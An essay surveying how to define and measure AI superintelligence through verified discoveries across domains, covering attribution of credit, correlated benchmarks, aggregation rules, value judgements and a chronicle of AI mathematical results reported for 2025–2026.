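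Medical diagnosis shows how a better system can get a worse score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans contain a cancer and doctors can see only 80 of those cancers. If the doctors' labels serve as the answer key, a system that finds all 100 scores 98%, because it disagrees with the key on 20 scans, while a system that repeats the doctors' misses scores 100%. The missed cancers will show up later, but Manheim doubts that anyone will go back to check. Treatment advice is even harder to verify, because doctors would reject advice that looked wrong to them and never learn whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could test the advice, but an ethics committee would first have to approve a treatment that its own doctors thought harmful.

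Manheim expects that people will probably notice superhuman ability in mathematics, since a system can prove things that they cannot. Measuring that ability is a separate problem. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* tries to extend the IQ scale by estimating how rare a person with the same ability as an AI system would be. About one American in 8 million achieves a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to an IQ of 177. AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026. The method soon reaches its limit, because the rarest ability among 8 billion people is one in 8 billion, or an IQ of about 195, and anything beyond that has no human equivalent.

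An essay from February 2026, *Measuring ASI*, proposes that the stronger party should set the exam. A system would count as superintelligent if it could write questions that meet these conditions:

- Human experts cannot answer them, even with search engines, other AI models and similar tools.
- People can verify and easily understand the answers once they see them.
- The system has the answers.
- The system can also solve the questions without its answer key.

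The essay's author later added the last condition to exclude tricks. A laptop can choose two 300-digit primes, multiply them and output the product as a factoring problem. People can check the answer instantly but may be unable to find it, and the laptop has the factors only because it started with them. A commenter on *What AI scores* raised the same objection, using the example of the "Jewish problems". Soviet examiners used these questions, which had short solutions that were very hard to find, to fail Jewish applicants. To enforce the condition, an examiner could give the questions to a fresh copy of the system that has never seen the answers.

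The essay's author tried the exam on two models of the time, and both failed. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but when it wrote out the answer key, the first word broke the rule.

In effect, this exam is the discovery criterion, except that the system chooses the problems. That makes it a stronger test of judgement, and it doesn't need a list of famous open questions. It doesn't reduce the bias towards fields where answers are easy to check, because people must be able to verify every answer. It is also stricter about understanding, since a proof that takes up 17 million lines of code is verifiable but not "easily understood".

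### The system's share

Even a verified discovery may owe more to people than to the system. They can contribute in several ways:

- **Choosing the problem.** Someone decides which questions are worth the budget and may be within reach.
- **Writing the prompt.** It may contain a valuable hint, such as "look for a counterexample".
- **Building the surrounding software.** It can run many copies, supply tools and keep the model working. In Fulcrum's experiment, automatic messages told the model to continue whenever it stopped.
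- **Selecting among outputs.** An expert who picks the one good draft out of 50 supplies up to 5.6 bits of information.
- **Checking.** Someone spots the false arguments and sends the model back to try again.

Companies often stress how little expertise the prompt contained. METR quotes one case in which an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that even when a prompt is generic, expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model or verifying the solution.

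A controlled comparison would isolate the system's contribution. An organiser takes 300 open problems of similar difficulty and divides them at random into three groups of 100. Equally skilled teams work on the first group without the system and on the second group with it. Both get the same total budget, so the teams without the system can spend its cost on extra staff or other tools. The system works on the third group alone, with a standard prompt and automatic checking. Suppose the results are:

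people alone: 4 solved
system alone: 10 solved
people and system together: 24 solved

Adding the system to the people yields 20 more solutions (24 − 4), while adding the people to the system yields 14 more (24 − 10). These sum to 34, although there were only 24 solutions to share out, because each side makes the other more productive. One way to divide the credit, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised, is to average what each side adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

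system: ½ × (10 + 20) = 15
people: ½ × (4 + 14) = 9

The strictest count for the discovery criterion is the 10 problems that the system solved alone, which is useful for judging what the system could do without people. The most generous count is the 20 extra solutions, which is more useful for judging what a company could do with the system.

An experiment that compares groups with and without the system cannot settle the credit for a single famous result, because a problem can be solved for the first time only once. Mowshowitz asks how much Alpöge mattered to the Riemann proof, but there is no equivalent problem on which to test Claude without him. Earlier failed attempts can stand in roughly for the group without the system, although those people had different tools and budgets.

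In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes to subtract from a person's contribution everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. This is a reasonable way to evaluate mathematicians, but it doesn't measure the system's share. If the person and the system could each have done a step, neither would get credit for it when the same rule is applied to both. The person's share would also shrink as AI tools improve, even though the work stayed the same.

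Any of these methods needs an honest record of who did what. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami) reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. The true share may be higher, since people can leave it out. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. Without disclosure, some of a system's discoveries will count as human ones, which makes the system look weaker relative to the people it competes with.

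### Authorship

The dispute over authorship is partly about this question of who did the work, but it is also about who answers for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and should not go to automated systems. It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. Some AI companies have moved in the other direction. In February 2026 four physicists published a paper with OpenAI's Kevin Weil as a further author "on behalf of" the model they had used, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

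Giovanni Mongardi, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), doubts that anyone can claim authorship of a result that an AI system proved. He sees no way to distinguish giving a known question to a model, understanding the answer and writing it up from buying a finished paper, learning its content and rewriting it, which everyone condemns. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up a culture centred on priority and publication records and to value judgement, vision and deep understanding instead, which would make the question of authorship less important.

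Attribution under the discovery criterion concerns only what caused the discovery, so it doesn't need to settle who is listed as an author. An author takes credit for a result and also accepts responsibility for its errors, and an AI system can't accept responsibility in any ordinary sense. A journal could therefore list only human authors while an evaluator attributed the main idea to the system. The case for crediting human labour is stronger if the system copied its answer from a paper in its training data. If it only learned mathematics from such papers, it is in much the same position as a student who learned from textbooks.

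### Whether anyone has to understand the result

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. The medallists write that AI-conceived ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians do this work.

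Solving a famous problem without adding to human understanding resembles specification gaming on the scale of a whole field. Famous problems were a good measure of understanding as long as people could solve them only by understanding more. The Riemann proof shows how this can happen, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans.

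Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that mathematicians range from those who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He doesn't think either attitude is wrong.

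In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so building on computer-verified proofs made by machines adds to their tools. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants the field to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

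A proof that no person can follow may still count as a discovery, because the criterion measures what a system can do, while the medallists are concerned with what is good for mathematics. People still have to understand what the result claims, or they can't tell whether Lean has checked the right statement or whether anyone has a reason to want the result. When no automatic check exists, they also have to understand the argument, because they verify it by reading it.

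Judging how far a proof goes beyond routine work also requires following its argument. The measure of difficulty from Gowers and his colleagues, for instance, needs a list of hints, and nobody can write one for a proof that nobody has understood. For a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, the record of failed attempts is enough to show that the answer was non-obvious. A little-known conjecture has no such record, so an unreadable proof of it could satisfy the verification condition at once but leave the non-obviousness condition undecided until someone understands the proof.

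## What counts as many high-value domains

The discovery criterion requires results in at least k of N listed domains, so the count depends on how the list divides fields. Number theory is the study of whole numbers, and topology is the study of the features of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Universities treat them as separate research fields, but most people would call both mathematics. A system that proves an important theorem in each has succeeded in two domains if the list separates them, or in one if the list groups them under mathematics.

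### Where one domain ends and another begins

Domains can be counted by the training they require or by the abilities they use. A topologist would need years of study before doing research in number theory, which is a reason to count the two fields separately. But both consist of proofs that a computer can check, so a system that is good at one will probably be good at the other, which is a reason to count them together. Designing a molecule and deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery are both called medicine, but they require quite different skills, which suggests counting them as separate domains.

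Subject names are an unreliable guide to how the abilities of AI systems group together. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) maps language models' abilities in different exam subjects. Most subjects lie close to a general trait. But along the second most important direction in which they differ, which accounts for 17% of the variation, abstract algebra is on the same side as questions about moral scenarios, while college mathematics is far out on the other side.

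The size of the divisions matters too. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of AI agents on professional work, has 122 public tasks covering 55 sub-industries in 13 industry groups. The leading system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 56 of the tasks, or 45.9%. If each industry group has nine or ten tasks, the same pass rate could come entirely from six groups or include a pass in every sub-industry.

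Some results also belong to two fields. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used number theory to answer a question about points in the plane. If the rule gives half a result to each field, and a field needs one result to pass (m = 1), the disproof isn't enough for either field to pass. If the rule gives each field a full result, one theorem counts as two domains. Crediting only the field in which the question arose avoids both problems, but it ignores the connection between fields that makes such a result remarkable.

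### Domains that rise and fall together

Dividing the list finely would matter less if related domains counted for less. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview ten members of one family, who tell them less about a town than ten strangers would. If N scores have an average correlation r with one another, their effective number is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten domains with r = 0.6 therefore count as

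10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 1.6

The formula comes from how precisely the scores measure an average. The average of n independent scores, each with variance σ², has variance σ² ÷ n. If every pair of N scores has correlation r, the variance of their average is larger, at σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of domains. This number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, so with r = 0.6 a hundred domains count as fewer than 1.7.

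*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of AI models that grade other models' answers. The nine judges tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes counted as only about 2.2 independent ones. The first five judges supplied 90% of that.

The 0.6 figure is only an illustration, but AI test scores often correlate about that strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites averages of 0.56 and 0.73 from earlier research. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations of recent models. At that correlation, the twelve benchmarks count as 1.2.

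The formula assumes that all scores vary equally and that one average correlation describes every pair well enough. An average can hide weak correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a positive correlation for every pair of benchmarks it compares, but the correlation between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge is only 0.04. The formula also measures how much information the scores give about an average, whereas the discovery criterion counts passes.

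The value of r also depends on which systems are sampled. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two unrelated abilities will appear correlated in any sample that covers several years. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Among models released in the same month, r could be much lower. It could also differ for discoveries, but too few systems have made discoveries in several fields for anyone to estimate it well.

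Zhu's other results are a reason not to take "1.2 benchmarks" literally. With the linear methods that fitted the data best, three underlying factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

Discounting correlated domains can also penalise the breadth that the criterion is meant to detect, because a general ability would raise performance everywhere at once and so produce high correlations. But a narrow technique for problems that a computer can score would produce them too. Choosing domains with different kinds of check, such as formal proof, laboratory replication and clinical trials, helps to distinguish a general ability from a narrow one, because a single technique is less likely to succeed in all of them. The discount should apply only to evidence of breadth,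 since a cancer drug and a better battery are two benefits even if the same ability produced both.

### Adding up an uneven record

Present AI systems are much better in some domains than in others, so whether one counts as superintelligent can depend on the rule for combining domains. Suppose that evaluators score a system in ten domains, where 100 is the performance of the best human teams, and that it scores 500 in mathematics, 300 in algorithm design, 200 in programming, 120 in physics, 110 in chemistry, 90 in biology, 60 in medicine, 50 in engineering, 40 in economics and 30 in public policy.

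| Rule | Result | If the mathematics score doubles | If the public policy score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 150 | 200 | 153 |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 103 | 110 | 110 |
| Minimum | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Share of domains at 100 or more | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On average, this system performs at 1.5 times the level of the best human teams, but its minimum score is less than a third of their level. A developer who wants a higher average should work on mathematics, where the system is already far ahead. Doubling a score raises the geometric mean by the same amount whichever domain it is in. The minimum rises only when the weakest domain improves. Yudkowsky's definition implicitly uses the minimum, because it allows no weak domains.

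The discovery criterion uses the share of domains above a bar, where m is the bar and k ÷ N is the required share. Thousands of theorems can't make up for failure in medicine, but a system can fail in one domain and still qualify. The drawback is that progress below the bar doesn't count. If the bar is 100, a score of 90 adds no more than a score of 30, so a developer gains most by raising biology from 90 to 100 and leaving public policy at 30.

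Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied several of these rules to GPT-5's scores for ten cognitive abilities. The average was 58 out of 100, the geometric mean was 16, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, rounded to 0. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number 10,000 times larger, but still no more than one point out of 100, would have raised the geometric mean from 16 to about 40. Fourati prefers to average over the whole range of rules, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24, but this figure also depends on the substitute for zero.

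A single number can still be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score and finds that the score predicts most benchmark results well, though it does worse for specialised models. The paper cites an analysis of similar data that found a second dimension, "Claudiness", which links strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos calls a computing system a "savant" if it greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, as pocket calculators and protein-structure predictors do. Some people call such systems "narrow superintelligence", but Sotos objects that this corrupts a word that is supposed to imply breadth. In his illustration with 20 domains, the savant beats people in two and the superintelligence beats them in 17. A system that beats people in ten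 is neither, and the same is true of the invented system above, which leads in half of its domains. The discovery criterion has to set k somewhere between the savant and the superintelligence, and "many" is too vague to determine where.

### Value, and who decides it

"High-value" can describe a domain or a result. It is better to require each result to be valuable. Otherwise, a slightly better cough syrup would qualify simply because medicine is important. However, people measure value in conflicting ways.

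Suppose one drug saves 100,000 people a year who can each pay $20, and another slows baldness and earns $5 billion a year. By sales, the second drug is worth 2,500 times as much as the first. Counting lives saved reverses the order, but a discovery about black holes would then count for nothing. It also treats an extra month of life at age 90 the same as 70 extra years at age ten, a problem that counting years of life would avoid.

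If scientific importance counts as value, the study of black holes qualifies, but a field's importance can take decades to become clear. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy was glad to think that number theory had no use in war. By the end of the 1970s cryptographers had built codes on it, and those codes later protected military messages and online payments. A panel judging fields by their usefulness in 1940 would have left number theory off a list of high-value domains.

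These choices can change the verdict even when everyone agrees on what the system has done. Suppose a system has to reach the bar in domains that carry at least half of the total weight. One evaluator gives medicine and public policy 20% each and the other eight domains 7.5% each. The domains where the hypothetical system reaches the bar then add up to 37.5%, so it fails. Another evaluator gives the 20% weights to mathematics and programming instead, and the system passes with 62.5%. A company with a system like this one will be tempted to choose the second set of weights, while a patients' group would probably prefer the first.

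No set of weights will be neutral, for the reasons Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give, but evaluators can at least rely on commitments that people made before the result appeared, such as prizes or research budgets. If public funders spent $200 million looking for a treatment, that shows they wanted it before they knew who would find it. This method favours problems that affect rich and well-organised groups, and it misses discoveries that nobody had thought to want.

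A harmful discovery can meet every other condition. A nerve agent deadlier than any known one would be an improvement on a stated measure, and an army might want it. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the definition. A prize can exclude it, but a regulator who wants to know what a system can do should include it, because designing a poison can take as much ability as designing a medicine. Evaluators would have to rely on indirect evidence to verify the discovery, however, since nobody can responsibly make and test the weapon.

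Other discoveries help some people and harm others. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), a running list of AI milestones, includes a case from October 2026 in which researchers used language models to find flaws in German law. Several regulations may be void because they cite the wrong legal basis. One finding may restore overtime protection for some soldiers, and another may open lobbyists' confidential submissions to the public. Lawmakers can use the same method to repair the law, but it can also help people attack rules they want to escape.

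Sotos argues that a system's breadth matters little to how dangerous it is. A superintelligence has to excel at everything, including biotechnology, so software that excels only at biotechnology should arrive no later, and malicious people could use it. He imagines 3,000 biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in any year, so its median survival time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance shortens that time by 28 days.

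That reassuring figure depends on assuming that the superintelligence has the same odds as a single biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance per year, which he calculates is equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. In his formula, this cuts the median to about 13 years. He argues that 50,000 people with the necessary skills are a likelier and more immediate prospect than such a superintelligence. Whether or not his comparison holds, a savant may be dangerous long before it meets any requirement for breadth.

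### Attempts to make breadth concrete

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, borrows the idea for a scale of AI systems that runs from fixed automation at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5. Evaluators divide a set of tasks into N families and compare the system with teams of experts under the same constraints. For each family, they calculate

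margin = (system's average quality − experts' average quality) ÷ standard error of the difference

The system covers a family if its margin there reaches a threshold fixed in advance, for example 2. Coverage is the number of families covered divided by N, and level 5 requires at least 0.95. With 20 families, this would allow one failure. But level 5 also requires the margin to reach the threshold in every family, which allows no failures and so demands all domains rather than "virtually all" of them. Chojecki acknowledges that this stricter condition makes the 0.95 requirement redundant and keeps it "as a reminder".

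The margin measures how sure the evaluators are that the system is better, not how much better it is. With enough tasks, a system that is barely better than the experts can therefore meet a standard meant for one that far exceeds them. Suppose the system's quality exceeds the experts' by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5 standard errors, so the system fails. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.002 and the margin is 5 standard errors, so it passes easily.

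Level 5 has further conditions, including low cost per task, continued self-improvement, and innovation. The innovation condition measures how often the system adopts new tools and successfully revises itself, so a system that cured several diseases without changing its own software would fail it. Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system will eventually reach level 5, but the proof assumes that every margin below the threshold keeps growing at some minimum rate. The paper tests no real systems and reports only synthetic scores.

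*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that has results. It contains 60 projects, selected from more than 1,300 research ideas, in 11 sciences ranging from mathematics and astronomy to medicine and robotics. Mathematics counts as one domain. Each project comes in four versions with the same data, goal and scoring but different amounts of help. In one project, the system receives measurements of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict its future state.

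| Version | Help in this project | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The equation and a detailed procedure for solving it | 50.91 |
| B2 | The type of equation and some suitable methods | 29.10 |
| B3 | Only the data and the goal | 26.62 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 |

The averages cover 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The best B3 score was 51.60, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, and no other combination exceeded 50. Most of the drop comes from removing the detailed procedure. Removing the name of the method as well lowers scores by only another 2.5 points, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems are worse at carrying out a method than at choosing one. The software also affected scores, with Kimi K2.7's overall score rising from 19.72 to 27.34 when it was moved from one program to another.

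OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the design is now more informative than the scores. Comparing versions of one project measures human help, which is necessary for attributing discoveries under the discovery criterion. But the total is an average over projects, so it doesn't guarantee breadth. A system with perfect scores on 31 projects and zero on the other 29 would get 51.7, slightly more than the best system did.

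ASI-Bench also doesn't test for discoveries. Every project has a reference result that the benchmark's builders had already computed. So a perfect score would show that a system can do varied research without guidance, but not that it can find anything people had missed. The projects run entirely on computers, and the score doesn't reflect whether anyone needs the results.

Thompson's checklist covers many more areas of life. Its fifty items include a major new proof, a new chemical element, an AI-run company worth a trillion dollars, the end of crime and faster-than-light travel. Thompson gives no rule for choosing them and describes them as "my favourite upcoming ASI milestones" and as one lens among others. Some items may be impossible, since known physics appears to rule out travelling faster than light. Others, such as a ban on human drivers, depend on political decisions. Many also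 overlap. Five concern links between brains and machines, and two of these are reaching a million users and reaching a billion, so achieving the second guarantees the first.

The list of evidence is public and dated, and mistakes remain visible. Thompson recorded Miotti's Maya site as progress towards a new discovery, then marked the entry as withdrawn after the correction. But the evidence only loosely matches the items it counts towards. Two planets that amateurs found in telescope data with help from Anthropic's Claude count as partial progress towards colonising another planet, and the flaws in German law count towards a country governed by AI. The list also stopped covering mathematics in May 2026, so it no longer gives a full picture of AI discoveries.

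On the same page, Thompson defines superintelligence as expert-level performance in practically any field, and elsewhere as surpassing the most gifted human minds. Under a third rule, a model is probably superintelligent if it scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam and above 90% on GPQA, two sets of difficult academic questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to do so, in February 2026, although it had failed the puzzle-setting exam in *Measuring ASI*. By this rule, a model could count as superintelligent without completing any of the fifty items.

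## What AI systems had discovered by late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had made verified discoveries in mathematics, programming, computer security and biology. Most of the clearly non-obvious ones were in mathematics, where eighteen months earlier the best-documented AI results had been small numerical improvements.

### Mathematics in 2025

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, uses a language model to modify the better ones, scores the new versions automatically and repeats. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The programs were usually search methods that had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction so far, rather than programs that constructed an answer directly. One compute-intensive call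 to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute.

AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems (34%), matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Unusually, the team reported every problem it tried, so the success rate isn't inflated by leaving out failures. Terence Tao, a member of the team, described AI's record in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

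Few of the 23 improvements would meet the non-obviousness condition. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another member of the team, said that an expert might have obtained any one of them in a few months, while the team needed a day or two and often had no expertise in the area. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but that nobody had taken the time to find.

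The researchers also measured how much a hint could help AlphaEvolve. They asked it for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite q × q grid that, for every point in the grid, contains nearly all of some line through that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q of the grid's points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how, and it found sets that did so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint increased the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about 1,030,000.

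### The proofs of 2026

AI systems solved much more important problems in the summer of 2026 than they had before. TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes ten results with Lean proofs, including one on Ramsey numbers that settled an Erdős problem. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each, so the ten are the successes from a longer list of attempts.

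By August, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. A computer can easily check a counterexample like this by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means nothing can reverse it.

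In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that they sometimes predict infinite speeds. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Scientific American reports that the proof passed Lean, and that its origin is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a hint about which method to try, which could help a great deal on a problem this hard.

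OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and wrote that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". People were also still making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

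Later that month OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of papers on how hard problems are for computers to solve. Thompson also lists a proof that quantum chromodynamics, which describes the force that binds quarks, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Both results have Lean proofs. Other AI results in physics are easier to discount. Agents running Google's Gemini 4 took only hours to find exact solutions for confining plasma in asymmetrical fusion reactors, but someone had posed the question only weeks earlier, so there was no long record of failed attempts.

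Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, followed on 20 November. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, and AI had already reduced this distance to 3/8 (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions.

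Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n table are almost the same formula, except that half the terms of the determinant have minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that nothing comparable is possible for permanents. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum sizes that the two proofs establish for a circuit that computes the permanent. Leaving out constants in the exponents, they are:

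Anthropic: exp((log n)^(4/3))
OpenAI: exp((log n)^(5/4))

Both eventually exceed every polynomial, because a polynomial grows only like exp(C × log n) for some constant C.

A more modest AI proof, about quantum parallel repetition, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a result is non-obvious. It concerns how quickly the chance of winning them all falls when players who share entangled particles play many games at once. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts from his own paper and goes further by using techniques that specialists in two other areas of mathematics probably know "in some collective fashion". A well-chosen team might therefore have found the proof, and the same may be true of the unit distance disproof.

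### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and each is a sum of n products, so the obvious method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The four entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level. Doubling n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, for a total of

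7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The best upper bound reached 2.3755 in 1990 and then barely moved. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a list of open problems from August 2026, notes that broad generalisations of the leading method cannot prove a bound below about 2.3078.

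OpenAI's model avoided that barrier by starting from the multiplication of polynomials, and in October the company published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a more elementary proof that shows where the number comes from. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1), but to carry out only c multiplications. They first form c combinations,

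E_j = P_j − z × P_(j+1)

and multiply each by A. They then multiply the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving

A × P₁ − z^c × A × P_(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms involve different powers of z, so we can read off A × P₁ separately. Subtracting it from A × E₁ gives A × P₂, and the rest follow in turn.

This saves nothing yet, because each combination is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. But a larger c leaves a gap of unused powers between the two remaining terms, and the useful part of one more product fits into it. The c multiplications now give c + 2 outputs. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and applies it to all three dimensions of the matrix problem. The result is a recursive method like Strassen's, whose exponent can be anything above

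3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

The 2 comes from the two extra outputs and the 3 from the longer inputs. With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which beats the human record of 2.371. With c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Earlier lower bounds on the number of multiplications were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², so ω could still have been 2. The new bound is n^(9/4) ÷ 2. For n = 10,000 that is 5n², twice the older bound, and the gap grows with n.

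*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines a proof by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, people could use it repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually reduce the computation below the minimum that a separate theorem sets for that task, so no such method exists.

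The discovery was non-obvious because both the result and the fact that it was proved were surprising. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. He had also thought that proving any lower bound above 2 might be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The paper's theorem also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems, such as the real numbers. By the end of November, people outside OpenAI had re-proved only the upper bound, so the lower bound depends on the Lean proof. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends the upper bound to whole numbers. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication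 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), available by 27 October, explains the upper bound to other specialists.

The discovery's value is mainly theoretical. It settles a question that people had worked on for more than fifty years, but Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are so large that it would only save time on impossibly big matrices.

### Algorithms and engineering

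Discoveries that do make computers faster have been smaller. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which is valuable at the scale of Gemini's training, but Google measured the reduction on its own systems.

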